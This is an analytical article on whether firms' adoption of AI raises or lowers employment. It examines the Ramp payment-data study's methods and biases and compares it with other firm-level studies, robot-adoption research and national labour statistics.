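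These percentages look higher than the Census Bureau's partly because they cover only firms that use AI. In August 2026, 61% of the region's service firms used it, so the 4% of those firms that laid people off were about 2.4% of all service firms. That is close to the 2% of American firms that reported a decrease in headcount to the Census Bureau.

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI at all. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares Census respondents' plans with actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to their forecasts. TechInformed reported that in the last quarter of 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and that just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

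Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are less settled. British executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in early 2025 expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. In another survey around the end of that year, they expected a cut of 1.4%. The forecasts are also harder to check, because researchers who survey these executives again in 2028 will be comparing the forecasts with another set of estimates.

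## Company records of AI spending and hiring

Payment records show what firms spend on AI without relying on executives' estimates. Kharazian and colleagues used Ramp's card and bill payments from January 2021 to February 2026 to get the date, amount and vendor of each AI purchase by 21,559 American firms. They matched each firm's web domain to a company in Revelio's database to get its monthly headcount.

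In the data, a firm counts as an adopter from the first month in which it begins three straight months of spending at least $100 a month on AI. This rule excludes firms where an employee tries a subscription once and cancels it. It also excludes firms whose staff use free chatbots or that pay for AI some other way, so some of the "never-adopters" do use AI.

The researchers then sort adopters by how much they spend per employee each month:

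intensity = AI spending in the first three months ÷ (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

The top third, 1,664 firms, are high-intensity adopters and spend an average of $33.67 per employee a month. The other 3,969 are low-intensity adopters and spend $2.78. Total spending per firm differs much less, at very roughly $900 a month for high-intensity firms and $540 for low-intensity ones, because the former average about 27 workers and the latter about 193. The high-intensity label therefore reflects a firm's small size at least as much as its enthusiasm for AI.

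### Headcount after adoption

Over the 24 months after adoption, high-intensity firms had on average 10.2% more workers than if they had grown like similar firms that had not yet adopted. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. For low-intensity firms, the estimate is −0.6%, with an interval from about −4% to +3%, so there was no detectable change.

Entry-level headcount rose 12.0% at high-intensity firms. "Entry-level" means the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority grades, regardless of the worker's age. The entry-level share of the workforce rose by 1.15 percentage points at these firms and fell by 0.52 points at low-intensity firms, though low-intensity firms had about ten times as many entry-level workers per firm. Sales staff at high-intensity firms grew by 10.3%, administrative staff by 7.8%, engineers by 7.3% and customer service staff by 6.3%. Kharazian and colleagues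 found no strong relation between how exposed a type of work seemed to AI and how much its headcount grew, as one would expect if the whole company was expanding for any reason.

The 10.2% is an average over a gap that kept widening:

| Months since adoption | Extra headcount at high-intensity firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 12 | 21% |
| 18 | 32% |
| 24 | 57% |

If every month counted equally, the average would be around 20%. The published figure is lower, presumably because many firms adopted AI recently and contribute data only for the first months after adoption.

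Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the start is slow because firms take time to learn what the tools are good for. But a firm with a new hiring plan would show the same pattern, because it can buy software in a day but needs a year or more to fill its new posts.

The later estimates are also so large that it is hard to attribute all of the growth to AI. For a firm of 27 people, 57% growth is about 15 extra workers. At the average salary in these firms, those workers would cost $1.9 million a year, while the firm's AI bill starts at about $11,000 a year. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, proposes that AI lets a small firm build software or handle its finances without first hiring a team, which opens up new lines of business. That surely happens at some firms, but a successful product or a round of investment seems more likely to explain much of the average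 growth.

### Why later adopters make a better comparison

Firms that bought AI already differed from other firms before they bought it. They had grown faster in the previous year, and high-intensity adopters had been growing fastest, at a median of 8.9%, compared with 6.0% for adopters as a whole. Among adopters, 34% had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of never-adopters, and 54% were in information, finance or professional services, compared with 26%. Adopters also paid higher average salaries, about $110,000 compared with $94,000.

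Headcounts from a single date are even less informative. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) shows that technology companies with advanced AI adoption have much larger workforces than other technology companies, while in other sectors the relationship is weak. This may be because large technology companies adopt AI most deeply, which is the paper's own interpretation.

Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare each adopter with firms that adopt later. Suppose one company starts paying for AI in January 2024 and another in June 2025. Until May 2025, the second company can stand in for what the first would have done without AI. Both are the kind of company that eventually pays for AI, so the comparison removes many of the lasting differences between buyers and non-buyers. For firms that adopt in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is:

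effect(g, t) = change in log headcount from month g − 1 to month t at firms that adopt in month g, minus the same change at firms that adopt after month t

The researchers calculate this separately for high- and low-intensity firms, adjust for sector, and average the results. Firms leave the comparison group once they adopt AI. Some older methods keep them in it, which makes the effect on newer adopters look too small if AI is raising headcount at the earlier adopters.

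The estimates depend on the comparison group. Low-intensity adopters appear to gain 6.5% when compared with firms that never adopted, but the gain disappears when they are compared with later adopters. The same change lowers the estimate for high-intensity adopters only from 12.6% to 10.2%.

### What else could explain the gap

A comparison with later adopters still assumes that the timing of adoption is unrelated to a firm's other plans. Kharazian and colleagues check for pre-trends in 11 of the 12 months before adoption, using the last month as the baseline. They find no statistically significant differences for low-intensity firms, but they find them in three of the 11 months for high-intensity firms. If the months were independent, chance alone would produce three or more about 1.5% of the time. But headcount changes slowly, and an unusual period can affect several months in a row, so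 the three differences are weaker evidence of a pre-trend than that figure suggests. The check still gives less support to the comparison for high-intensity firms, which produce the headline result.

Even passing this check perfectly would not rule out another change that happens when a firm adopts AI. A startup that raises $10 million may buy AI subscriptions in the same month that it approves 20 new jobs. Until then, its headcount could have matched that of a startup that raises money a year later. In *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, PYMNTS quotes Kharazian responding to the selection objection by saying that, among firms growing at similar rates, "their growth accelerates following AI adoption". This answers the concern that adopters were already growing faster, but the startup's growth would also accelerate after it adopted AI, even if the funding caused all the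 hiring.

The definition of AI spending adds to the difficulty because it includes rented graphics processors and payments to use models through a company's own software. A startup that sells an AI product buys these to run it, so its spending rises as it signs up customers. Its growth reflects demand for AI products and provides little evidence of what happens when an ordinary firm gives AI tools to its staff.

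This may partly explain why the gain is statistically significant only in the Information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. High-intensity adopters there grew by 13.4%, and they passed the check in all 11 months, which is a point in the study's favour. The estimates for finance, for industry and trade, and for consumer services are all slightly below zero. But the sector samples are small. The interval for Information runs from about 1% to 27%, and the one for professional services from −3% to 18%, so the study can't establish that the two sectors differ.

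The intensity measure may also bias the comparison in favour of early adopters. Kharazian and colleagues divide each firm's AI spending by its headcount just before it adopts, and for a comparison firm that date falls after the earlier adopters have started. For example, say the cutoff for high intensity is $20 per employee, and a firm of 35 people will spend $600 a month when it adopts next year. If the firm shrinks to 25 people before then, its intensity is $24 and it joins the high-intensity comparison group, but if it grows to 45, its intensity is $13 and it doesn't. The high-intensity comparison group would then contain too many firms that had shrunk, which would make earlier adopters look better, and the low-intensity group would contain too many that had grown. The size of the bias depends on how closely AI spending follows headcount. Sorting firms by their size on one fixed date,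 before any of them adopted, would reduce it.

The estimate for month 24 deserves the least weight. The researchers need three months of spending to classify a firm, and their data end in February 2026, so the last comparison firms adopted AI in December 2025. This means only firms that adopted by November 2023 have a comparison group two years later. The 57% estimate comes from comparing companies that bought AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release with companies that waited more than two years longer, and the two groups are unlikely to be similar.

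### How many jobs the gain amounts to

The study's averages are firm-weighted, so they don't give a number of jobs. Multiplying the number of firms in each group by their average headcount gives a rough idea of how many people the results cover:

| Group | Firms | Average headcount | Workers | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | 15,926 | 103.9 | 1,655,000 | 67% |
| Low intensity | 3,969 | 193.4 | 768,000 | 31% |
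| High intensity | 1,664 | 26.7 | 44,000 | 2% |

High-intensity firms employ about 44,000 people, so a 10.2% gain is about 4,500 jobs, or 0.2% of employment in the sample. These figures are approximate because the headcounts come from different dates, December 2024 for firms that never adopted AI and the month before adoption for the others. The 10.2% is also an average of firms' growth, so if the larger high-intensity firms grew less than the smaller ones, the gain is fewer than 4,500 jobs.

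Low-intensity firms, with 768,000 workers, affect the total far more. Their estimated employment change of −0.6% is a loss of about 4,600 jobs, which would cancel the whole gain at high-intensity firms. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it isn't evidence of a loss, but its confidence interval runs from about 28,000 fewer jobs to 20,000 more. The study is therefore fairly informative about small firms that spend heavily on AI, but it can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment across the firms in its sample. It also doesn't count jobs that adopters' competitors may have lost.

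### How the companies and others present the result

Ramp and Revelio both have a commercial interest in the subject. Ramp handles its customers' payments to AI vendors, and HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* describes it as an AI finance platform. Revelio sells workforce data. Ramp's payment records are private, so outside economists cannot simply rerun the analysis.

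The paper's claims are more cautious than its publicity. The paper describes AI adoption as "associated with" higher employment and leaves open how AI might cause the growth. Ramp's announcement, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, advises business owners who have tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". Kharazian published the same letter under the headline that AI isn't killing jobs, but a study of Ramp's own customers cannot establish that for the whole economy. *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further. It calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet that AI complements workers and concludes that policymakers should speed up adoption.

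Commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong. Kharazian and colleagues published the failed checks, the null result for two thirds of adopters and the sector estimates, all of which weaken their headline result. A few months earlier, one of these researchers had also used Ramp's data to show that firms were replacing freelancers with AI.

### Other measures of adoption

That earlier paper, *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), is one of several studies that link AI to firms' decisions about labour. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), from the Federal Reserve, used online job advertisements. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) matched an official French survey of technology use to payroll records. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) used what managers of listed companies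 told investors. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) looked for AI skills on employees' résumés.

| Study | Measure of adoption | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments to AI vendors | Firms that adopt later | Headcount up 10% with high intensity, no detectable change with low |
| Liu and Webber, by industry | Share of firms that report using AI | Industries with less AI use | No clear change in job postings |
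| Liu and Webber, by firm | AI skills in a firm's earlier job postings | The same firm at other times, allowing for national trends | Postings up by about 0.1% at most |
| Aghion and colleagues | Survey answers, 2017 to 2020 | Non-adopters in the same broad industry | Headcount and sales up about 5% |
| Babina and colleagues | AI skills on résumés | Firms that invest less in AI | Faster growth in employment and sales |
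| Rice and Guerrini | Statements on earnings calls | Similar listed firms that never adopt | Employment growth about 1 point a year lower |
| Stevens | Reliance on freelancers before ChatGPT | Firms that relied on them less | Less freelance spending, more AI spending |

The two studies of earlier AI found growth, but generative AI is a different technology. Babina and colleagues, whose results Kharazian and colleagues summarise, measured investment in people with AI skills. This measure suits companies that build their own systems better than companies that buy a chatbot. The French firms adopted AI before 2021, so their results do not show the effects of generative AI.

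Aghion and colleagues followed 232 firms that adopted AI and 636 that did not from 2014 to 2022. The adopters were again unlike the rest, with 108 employees on average against 35, and three times the share of engineers. Employment grew at adopting firms even in occupations that researchers had classed as replaceable by AI. In those occupations, it rose when firms used AI in production or computer security and fell slightly when they used it for administration. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in demand could have led firms both to adopt AI and to hire, a weakness the Ramp study shares. Their comparison group was also made up of firms that had not adopted AI by 2020, rather than firms about to adopt it.

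Liu and Webber analysed job postings from September 2023 to November 2025, with firm-level data on about a million firms, and tested whether AI adoption predicted postings 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later. Firms that had asked for AI skills posted slightly more jobs a month later, but the association shrank steadily and vanished at 12 months. The gap in the Ramp data widened over time instead, although the two outcomes differ, since a firm that posts extra jobs for a few months can keep the extra workers for years. The fading association fits well with the explanation that firms in the middle of a hiring drive advertise all kinds of jobs, including some that mention AI.

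Liu and Webber call the firm-level results "precisely-estimated null effects" and say that even the small positive association is probably not causal. Their industry-level results are much less precise. With about 10% of firms using AI, the six-month estimate is compatible with a change in postings from a 4% decrease to a 3% increase. They also point out that a firm's total postings can stay level while it swaps one kind of job for another.

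Rice and Guerrini found that employment grew more slowly at companies that adopted AI, the opposite of what Kharazian and colleagues found. They had a language model read 340,361 earnings calls and flag statements that a company was using or investing in AI. The model's labels matched human labels 87% of the time in a test. They counted a company as an adopter once it made such statements in two consecutive quarters, then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that never adopted AI but had similar size, profits, debt and past growth. After adoption, employment at the adopters grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than at the other companies, which adds up to roughly 3% fewer workers after three years. Employment growth in the two groups had not differed significantly beforehand.

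The paper argues that the pattern changed with ChatGPT. Before its release, employment growth was 0.3 points lower at adopters than at the comparison companies, a difference that is not statistically significant. Afterwards it was 0.7 points lower, which is significant. But the difference between those two estimates is smaller than its margin of error, so the evidence that employment growth changed is weak. The evidence is stronger for revenue per employee, whose growth at adopters went from 1.4 points below that of the comparison companies to 1.6 points above.

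Selection could produce this negative result as well as Ramp's positive one. A company whose growth is slowing has good reason to talk to investors about AI, and Rice and Guerrini warn that some companies may have planned a restructuring at the same time. The samples also differ. Rice and Guerrini studied listed companies from many countries, while Ramp's heavy spenders are mostly small American firms, often with venture capital. AI could plausibly help a 27-person startup expand and let a mature company avoid replacing some workers who leave. But firm size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* that the smaller adopters in Denmark were the ones that fell behind their earlier growth.

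### Freelancers outside the headcount

Headcount also leaves out people who work for a firm but aren't its employees. Stevens studied Ramp customers that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. More than half had stopped by the second quarter of 2025. The firms that had relied on freelancers most spent only three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

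Stevens interprets this as firms replacing labour with much cheaper AI. He notes that the three-cent figure leaves out the wages of staff who build and run the AI tools, so it probably overstates the saving. Firms may also have dropped some of the freelancers' work or given it to employees. Firms that happened to use many freelancers in early 2022 would probably have used fewer later even without AI. Their freelance share had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it was already falling before ChatGPT.

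If Stevens is right, a firm that replaces its freelance copywriters with AI and hires two salespeople can appear in the Ramp and Revelio data only as a company that bought AI and grew. The copywriters would lose income, but because they are freelancers, no firm's headcount would fall.

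## How adopting firms can grow while total employment does not

Even if AI caused all the growth at heavy spenders in the Ramp data, total employment could have stayed level or fallen, because those firms may have taken customers from rivals that then cut jobs. Simple accounting shows how large those job losses would have to be to offset that growth.

Let s be the share of all workers whom adopters employ at the start, gA the percentage growth in adopters' employment, and gN the growth at all other firms. Then:

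total growth = s·gA + (1 − s)·gN

A comparison of firms instead estimates the gap gA − gN. The formula holds both for actual growth and for the part that AI causes, which is what matters here.

In a hypothetical economy with 1,000,000 workers, firms that adopt AI employ 300,000. AI lets the adopters cut prices, customers switch to them, and they add 10% to their staff, or 30,000 jobs. The firms that lost those customers cut 5% of their 700,000 jobs, or 35,000. Employment growth is 15 percentage points higher at the adopters than at the other firms, but the economy has lost 5,000 jobs, or 0.5%. A researcher who assumed that the adopters would have changed as the other firms did if they had not adopted AI would conclude that AI added 45,000 jobs at the adopters (15% of 300,000).

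The result changes if AI affects the other firms differently:

| | Adopters | Other firms | Gap | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to adopters | +10% | −5% | 15 points | −0.5% |
| Other firms notice nothing | +10% | 0% | 10 points | +3.0% |
| Adopters buy more from other firms | +10% | +2% | 8 points | +4.4% |

Adopters grow by 10% in every row, and the largest gap goes with the worst total.

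### The missing intercept

Researchers usually estimate the gap with a regression. Its simplest form is growth = a + b × adopter, where "adopter" is 1 for firms that use AI and 0 for the rest. The slope b is the gap in average growth between the two groups. The intercept a is average growth at the firms that don't use AI, which includes any effect AI had on them along with the effects of interest rates, consumer demand and everything else that influenced growth that year. Researchers can measure a, but the comparison can't show how much of it AI caused. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

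The formula is equivalent to total growth = gN + s·b. If the gap (b) is 15 points and adopters employ 30% of workers (s), AI changes total employment by gN plus 4.5 points. Total employment rises if AI reduces employment at the other firms by less than 4.5% and falls if the reduction is larger. A 15-point gap is consistent with either outcome.

Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains a framework by the economists Robert Minton and Casey Mulligan that separates three quantities: the gap between treated and untreated firms, the effect on the treated firms themselves, and the effect of treating the whole market. In the first row of the table, the gap is 15 points and the effect on adopters is 10%. Neither number measures the effect of universal adoption. If every firm used AI equally well, none could grow by winning customers from rivals without it.

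Offsetting losses are hardest to detect when adopters are a small part of the economy. If adopters employ 1% of workers and grow by 10%, other firms need to shrink by only 0.1% on average to cancel the gain. Adopters' growth would then exceed other firms' by 10.1 points, compared with 10 points if other firms lost nothing, and no study of firms could distinguish the two cases. Heavy spenders employ about 2% of workers in the Ramp sample and a far smaller share nationally, so a comparison could measure their growth almost perfectly and still miss an equal loss of jobs spread across all other firms.

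*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) combines comparisons between units with evidence from changes over time to estimate unit-level and aggregate effects together. It applies this method to government spending and stock market wealth. The method would be harder to apply to AI because, unlike the many times governments have raised and cut spending, the release of ChatGPT happened only once, a few months after interest rates began to rise.

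### How AI adoption affects other firms

An adopting firm can grow most directly by taking customers from its rivals. A design agency that uses AI to halve its prices will take clients from other agencies, which then need fewer designers. The rivals lose less if the cheaper agency mostly serves people who could not previously afford a designer.

A growing firm that has adopted AI also buys more from suppliers such as accountants, landlords and equipment makers, which may then hire. But AI can replace suppliers too. In the study by Stevens, the Ramp customers that cut their freelance spending reduced demand for labour outside their payrolls.

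Lower prices leave households with more to spend on other things. If AI lets an insurer cut its premiums, some of its customers will spend the difference in restaurants, and the restaurants may need more staff. A comparison between insurers would not count those jobs because they are in another industry. If the insurer keeps the savings as profit, the effect on employment depends on what its shareholders do with the money.

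Firms that adopt AI also compete for workers. When nearly everyone who wants a job has one, an expanding firm hires mostly from other employers, which must then pay more or manage with fewer staff. When unemployment is high, the firm can hire people without jobs, and total employment can rise. An adopting firm that cuts staff makes it easier for other employers to hire.

Finally, a study that follows only surviving firms leaves out rivals that lose too many customers and shut down. It also leaves out new companies, including any that cheap AI tools may help a few people start without the larger team they would once have needed.

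### What happened when factories bought robots

Industrial robots are the closest historical test, because economists have studied the firms that bought them together with their competitors. Acemoglu et al. (2025) report that most firm-level studies, including ones from France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States, find that firms that adopt robots expand employment. They caution that these firms are typically more productive than others and often on a different trend.

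In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. They identified 598 that bought robots in those years, using a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. The buyers made up 1% of the firms but employed 20% of the workers. Among firms with more than 5,000 workers, 12 of 21 bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer.

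Employment, measured in hours worked, grew 10.9% more at the buyers than at similar firms in the same industry and area. Weighting firms by employment lowers the figure to 5.4%. Buyers that exported also appear to have cut their export prices by 1% to 6%, depending on the weighting, though these estimates are imprecise. Lower prices would help them win customers.

To see what happened to competitors, the researchers calculated how far each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers across 258 detailed industries. A 10-point increase in robot adoption among a firm's competitors went with a 2.5% fall in its employment. Acemoglu and colleagues then added up the effects on buyers and on firms that faced competition from them:

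industry effect = (0.20 × 3.5%) − (0.156 × 25%) = 0.7% − 3.9% = −3.2%

Employment at firms that bought robots grew by 3.5%, after accounting for competition from other buyers. Because these firms employ only part of the workforce, their growth is multiplied by their share of employment to get its effect on the total. A firm lost an estimated 25% of its employment if all its competitors bought robots, and the average worker's employer faced about 15.6% of that competition, which implies an average loss of about 3.9%. This loss outweighed the buyers' growth, and employment in their industries ended up an estimated 3.2% lower.

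It makes sense for losses to exceed gains somewhat, because when a customer moves to a firm that needs fewer people per unit of output, the old supplier loses more work than the new one gains. But the French figures imply more than five jobs lost for each one gained, which seems too many for this mechanism alone and probably reflects imprecise estimates. All of the estimates for the industry are negative, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the competitor effect alone would put the industry change anywhere from a fall of about 6.5% to roughly zero. Controlling for broader industries shrinks the estimate to −1.2%. Comparing whole industries instead gives declines of 1.4% to 2.9%, none statistically significant at the 5% level.

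The study also can't rule out other causes. A surge of cheap imports, for example, could have pushed some firms to automate and led their competitors to cut jobs. The study recovers only part of the missing intercept. It accounts for customers taken from rivals but, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, not for jobs that higher productivity in one industry creates in others. The sample includes only firms active throughout the period, so it misses closures.

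Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, use data that cover closures, from an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. In a small group of firms present throughout, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while those that never adopted robots cut theirs by more than 20%. The adopters were already larger and more productive, but after adjusting for such differences, Koch and colleagues estimate that robots raised employment at adopters by about 10% relative to other firms.

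When robot users made half of their industry's sales, the other firms had about 10% fewer jobs than they would have had if no firm used robots. They were also more likely to close as robots spread. The effect on total employment depends on what the adopters' 10% measures. Suppose robot users also employ half of the workers. If the 10% is growth in the adopters' own employment, their gains and the other firms' losses cancel. If it is the gap between adopters and firms that lost 10%, the adopters didn't grow, and the industry lost 5% of its jobs.

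American factories show the same pattern, but with a smaller change in total employment. *Robots and Work* covers US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Employment at plants that adopted robots rose 15% relative to matched plants in the same industry and local labour market. Plants without robots lost jobs, and industry-level employment barely changed.

### How generative AI differs from robots

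Rivals can copy an AI purchase much more easily than a robot purchase. In France, four or five robots cost about 460,000 euros, whereas even the heavy spenders in the Ramp data began at about $34 per employee a month. A competitor can buy the same subscription the next day, but may need much longer to reorganise its work around it. If rivals catch up quickly, early adopters will have less time to take customers from them.

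Robots also went mainly to large manufacturers, while the heavy AI spenders are mostly small firms that sell software or services. Many of these firms can sell abroad, so an American software company that uses AI to win customers from a foreign rival can raise US employment while the job losses happen in other countries. Robots mostly make existing goods more cheaply, whereas cheaper programming may lead to new products. These could add to demand instead of moving it between firms, though cheaper programming could also produce many near-copies of the same app.

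The evidence on firms that adopt AI is more mixed than the evidence on robot buyers. Heavy spenders in the Ramp data grew about 10% more than their comparison firms, much as the French robot buyers did. But Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI raised labour productivity at European adopters by 4%, with no adverse effect on their employment. This doesn't show what happened at their competitors. If the adopters kept the same number of workers, they produced about 4% more, and unless total demand grew, other firms sold less.

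Industry figures help because they include both the firms that win customers and the competitors that lose them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues find that US and European industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, but they find no clear evidence of a link between adoption and employment. Job gains and losses within industries may have roughly cancelled out, or AI may so far have had little effect on employment at any firm. The comparison doesn't establish causation, and it leaves out effects that all industries share.

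### Why junior jobs rise in the Ramp data and fall in ADP's

Entry-level headcount rose 12% at firms that spend heavily on AI. In ADP's payroll data, however, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen far behind. Both findings can be right, partly because the studies cover different firms.

The 1,664 heavy spenders had an average of 9.9 entry-level workers each, so a 12% rise comes to about 2,000 jobs. ADP's panel covers millions of employees, overrepresents large firms, and includes few firms with under ten employees. ADP's clients are probably closer in size to the low-intensity adopters in the Ramp data, which average 193 workers. For those adopters, Kharazian and colleagues estimate a 1.7% fall in entry-level headcount, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So their results are no evidence that junior employment is growing at the larger firms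 that dominate ADP's panel. The results also don't show that size explains the difference between the two groups, because the researchers grouped firms by AI spending per employee, not by size.

The studies also define junior workers differently. Revelio's two lowest seniority grades, which are not based on age, cover about half the staff at the average firm that never adopted AI, whereas workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample. The Ramp figure also includes entry-level jobs whether or not AI can do much of the work, so firms could have added all the extra staff without hiring anyone under 26 in an occupation exposed to AI.

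Nobody has recalculated either result with the other's definition, but an indirect test suggests that the choice of definition might matter. The economists Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's seniority grades and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's data, using age instead of seniority, and the link remained. They mention the different definition and the different data as possible reasons.

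Both results are also differences between groups, so neither shows the overall change in employment, a problem known as the missing intercept. If junior headcount rose by 2% at heavy spenders and fell by 10% at the firms that bought AI later, the gap would still be 12 points. That could happen if many firms held back on junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had bought any yet. The ADP figure compares occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. A graduate who becomes a restaurant manager instead of a programmer could therefore widen the gap by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second. Across all occupations, employment in this age group fell by about 2%.

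ADP's balanced panel might also miss junior jobs at new firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by letting firms enter and leave the sample, and the results were similar. But the test can still leave out new firms, because a firm enters ADP's data only when it becomes a client, which may be years after it opened, if ever. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell 3.7% in this wider sample, while US payroll employment grew 3.1%. The wider sample evidently misses much of the growth in American jobs, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not fully reflect new businesses.

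Young workers may therefore have moved to firms that ADP doesn't cover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility because new business applications have run well above their pre-pandemic level, but they haven't tested it directly. They also cite early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs, so these firms are less likely to have hired many of the missing junior workers.

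The American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey of households, offers a partial check because it covers workers at all kinds of employers. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 2.2 points in the survey and 13.2 points in ADP's data. The overall difference is consistent with young workers moving to firms outside ADP's sample, but the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's data. If young programmers had simply left ADP's clients for startups in the same industries, the survey's gap there should be much smaller. The survey has a wide margin of error, and it can't rule out moves into other industries.

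A direct test would need records of both AI spending and workers' ages at the same firms. Researchers can't currently get this from ADP's files, because the firms in them are anonymous and can't be matched to AI purchases.

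## What national employment statistics can detect

National employment totals include the rivals, suppliers and new companies that comparisons of firms leave out. But they also reflect everything else that happened to the economy, so nobody can read AI's effect directly from them.

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In August they had added 162,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in August to 4.0% in November.

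Jobs and unemployment can fall together because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The labour force, which is everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The 6.9 million unemployed people were 4.0% of a labour force of about 172 million. If all 178,000 people who left had been unemployed, that alone would have lowered the rate by 0.1 percentage points, the whole of November's fall.

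Monthly job figures are also imprecise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' margin of error for a monthly change in payrolls is more than 100,000 jobs, so November's small loss could have been a modest gain. Revisions can be large too. The bureau cut its estimate of new jobs from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

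### What else moves the total

Economists disagreed about the November report, which can be explained without AI. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers can't find more people to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested instead that high interest rates and inflation may be making employers cautious.

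Interest rates affect employment because firms that pay more to borrow tend to expand less. Immigration adds both workers and customers, so a fall in immigration can slow job growth and lower the unemployment rate at the same time. Public spending also affects employment. Government employment fell by 12,000 in November while private employment rose by 6,000, so total employment would have risen slightly without the government cuts.

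A healthy total therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless. Suppose AI removes 400,000 jobs in a year while lower interest rates and higher public spending add a million. Employment rises by 600,000, and unemployment may well fall, but employment would have risen by a million without AI. A weak total such as November's is equally poor evidence that AI is doing damage.

Economic policy can hide even a large effect of AI in national employment totals. If AI put many people out of work, the Federal Reserve would probably cut interest rates, and some of those people would find jobs in industries that benefit from lower rates. The more of them who found jobs this way, the less the national total would change.

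### Comparing more and less exposed workers

Researchers therefore look within total employment for patterns that AI would be likely to produce. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measures how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. Its researchers wrote in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, they would expect fewer people to work in the occupations most at risk.

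The standard index of change in the mix of occupations adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the result. If clerks fall from 20% of workers to 17%, nurses rise from 10% to 12% and cooks rise from 5% to 6%, the index is (3 + 2 + 1) / 2 = 3, meaning 3% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

In 33 months of data, the Budget Lab found a broadly stable labour market. This is good evidence against mass automation of particular occupations, but an index of the occupational mix can't detect every sort of job loss. The mix wouldn't change if AI cut employment by 5% in every occupation, or if employers replaced young programmers with older ones.

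The Budget Lab's 2026 update compares exposed occupations with others more directly. It uses a form of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to comparison occupations whose earlier employment resembled that of the exposed ones. With data to the first quarter of 2026, it again found no clear relative decline, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

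*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, sorted occupations in the household survey (CPS) into five groups by AI exposure and compared their unemployment rates. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers also hadn't become more likely to leave the labour force or to move into less exposed occupations. Four other measures of exposure gave similar results, although two of the five measures showed unemployment rising 0.2 to 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

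When SIEPR extended the comparison into 2026, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed. The most exposed had still done slightly better, but their advantage had shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08, so a comparison starting in early 2025 would have shown them falling behind. This isn't strong evidence of harm from AI, because the two calculations may average different months, and construction and other less exposed industries may have recovered from an earlier slump. But the 2025 result is now too out of date to be reassuring.

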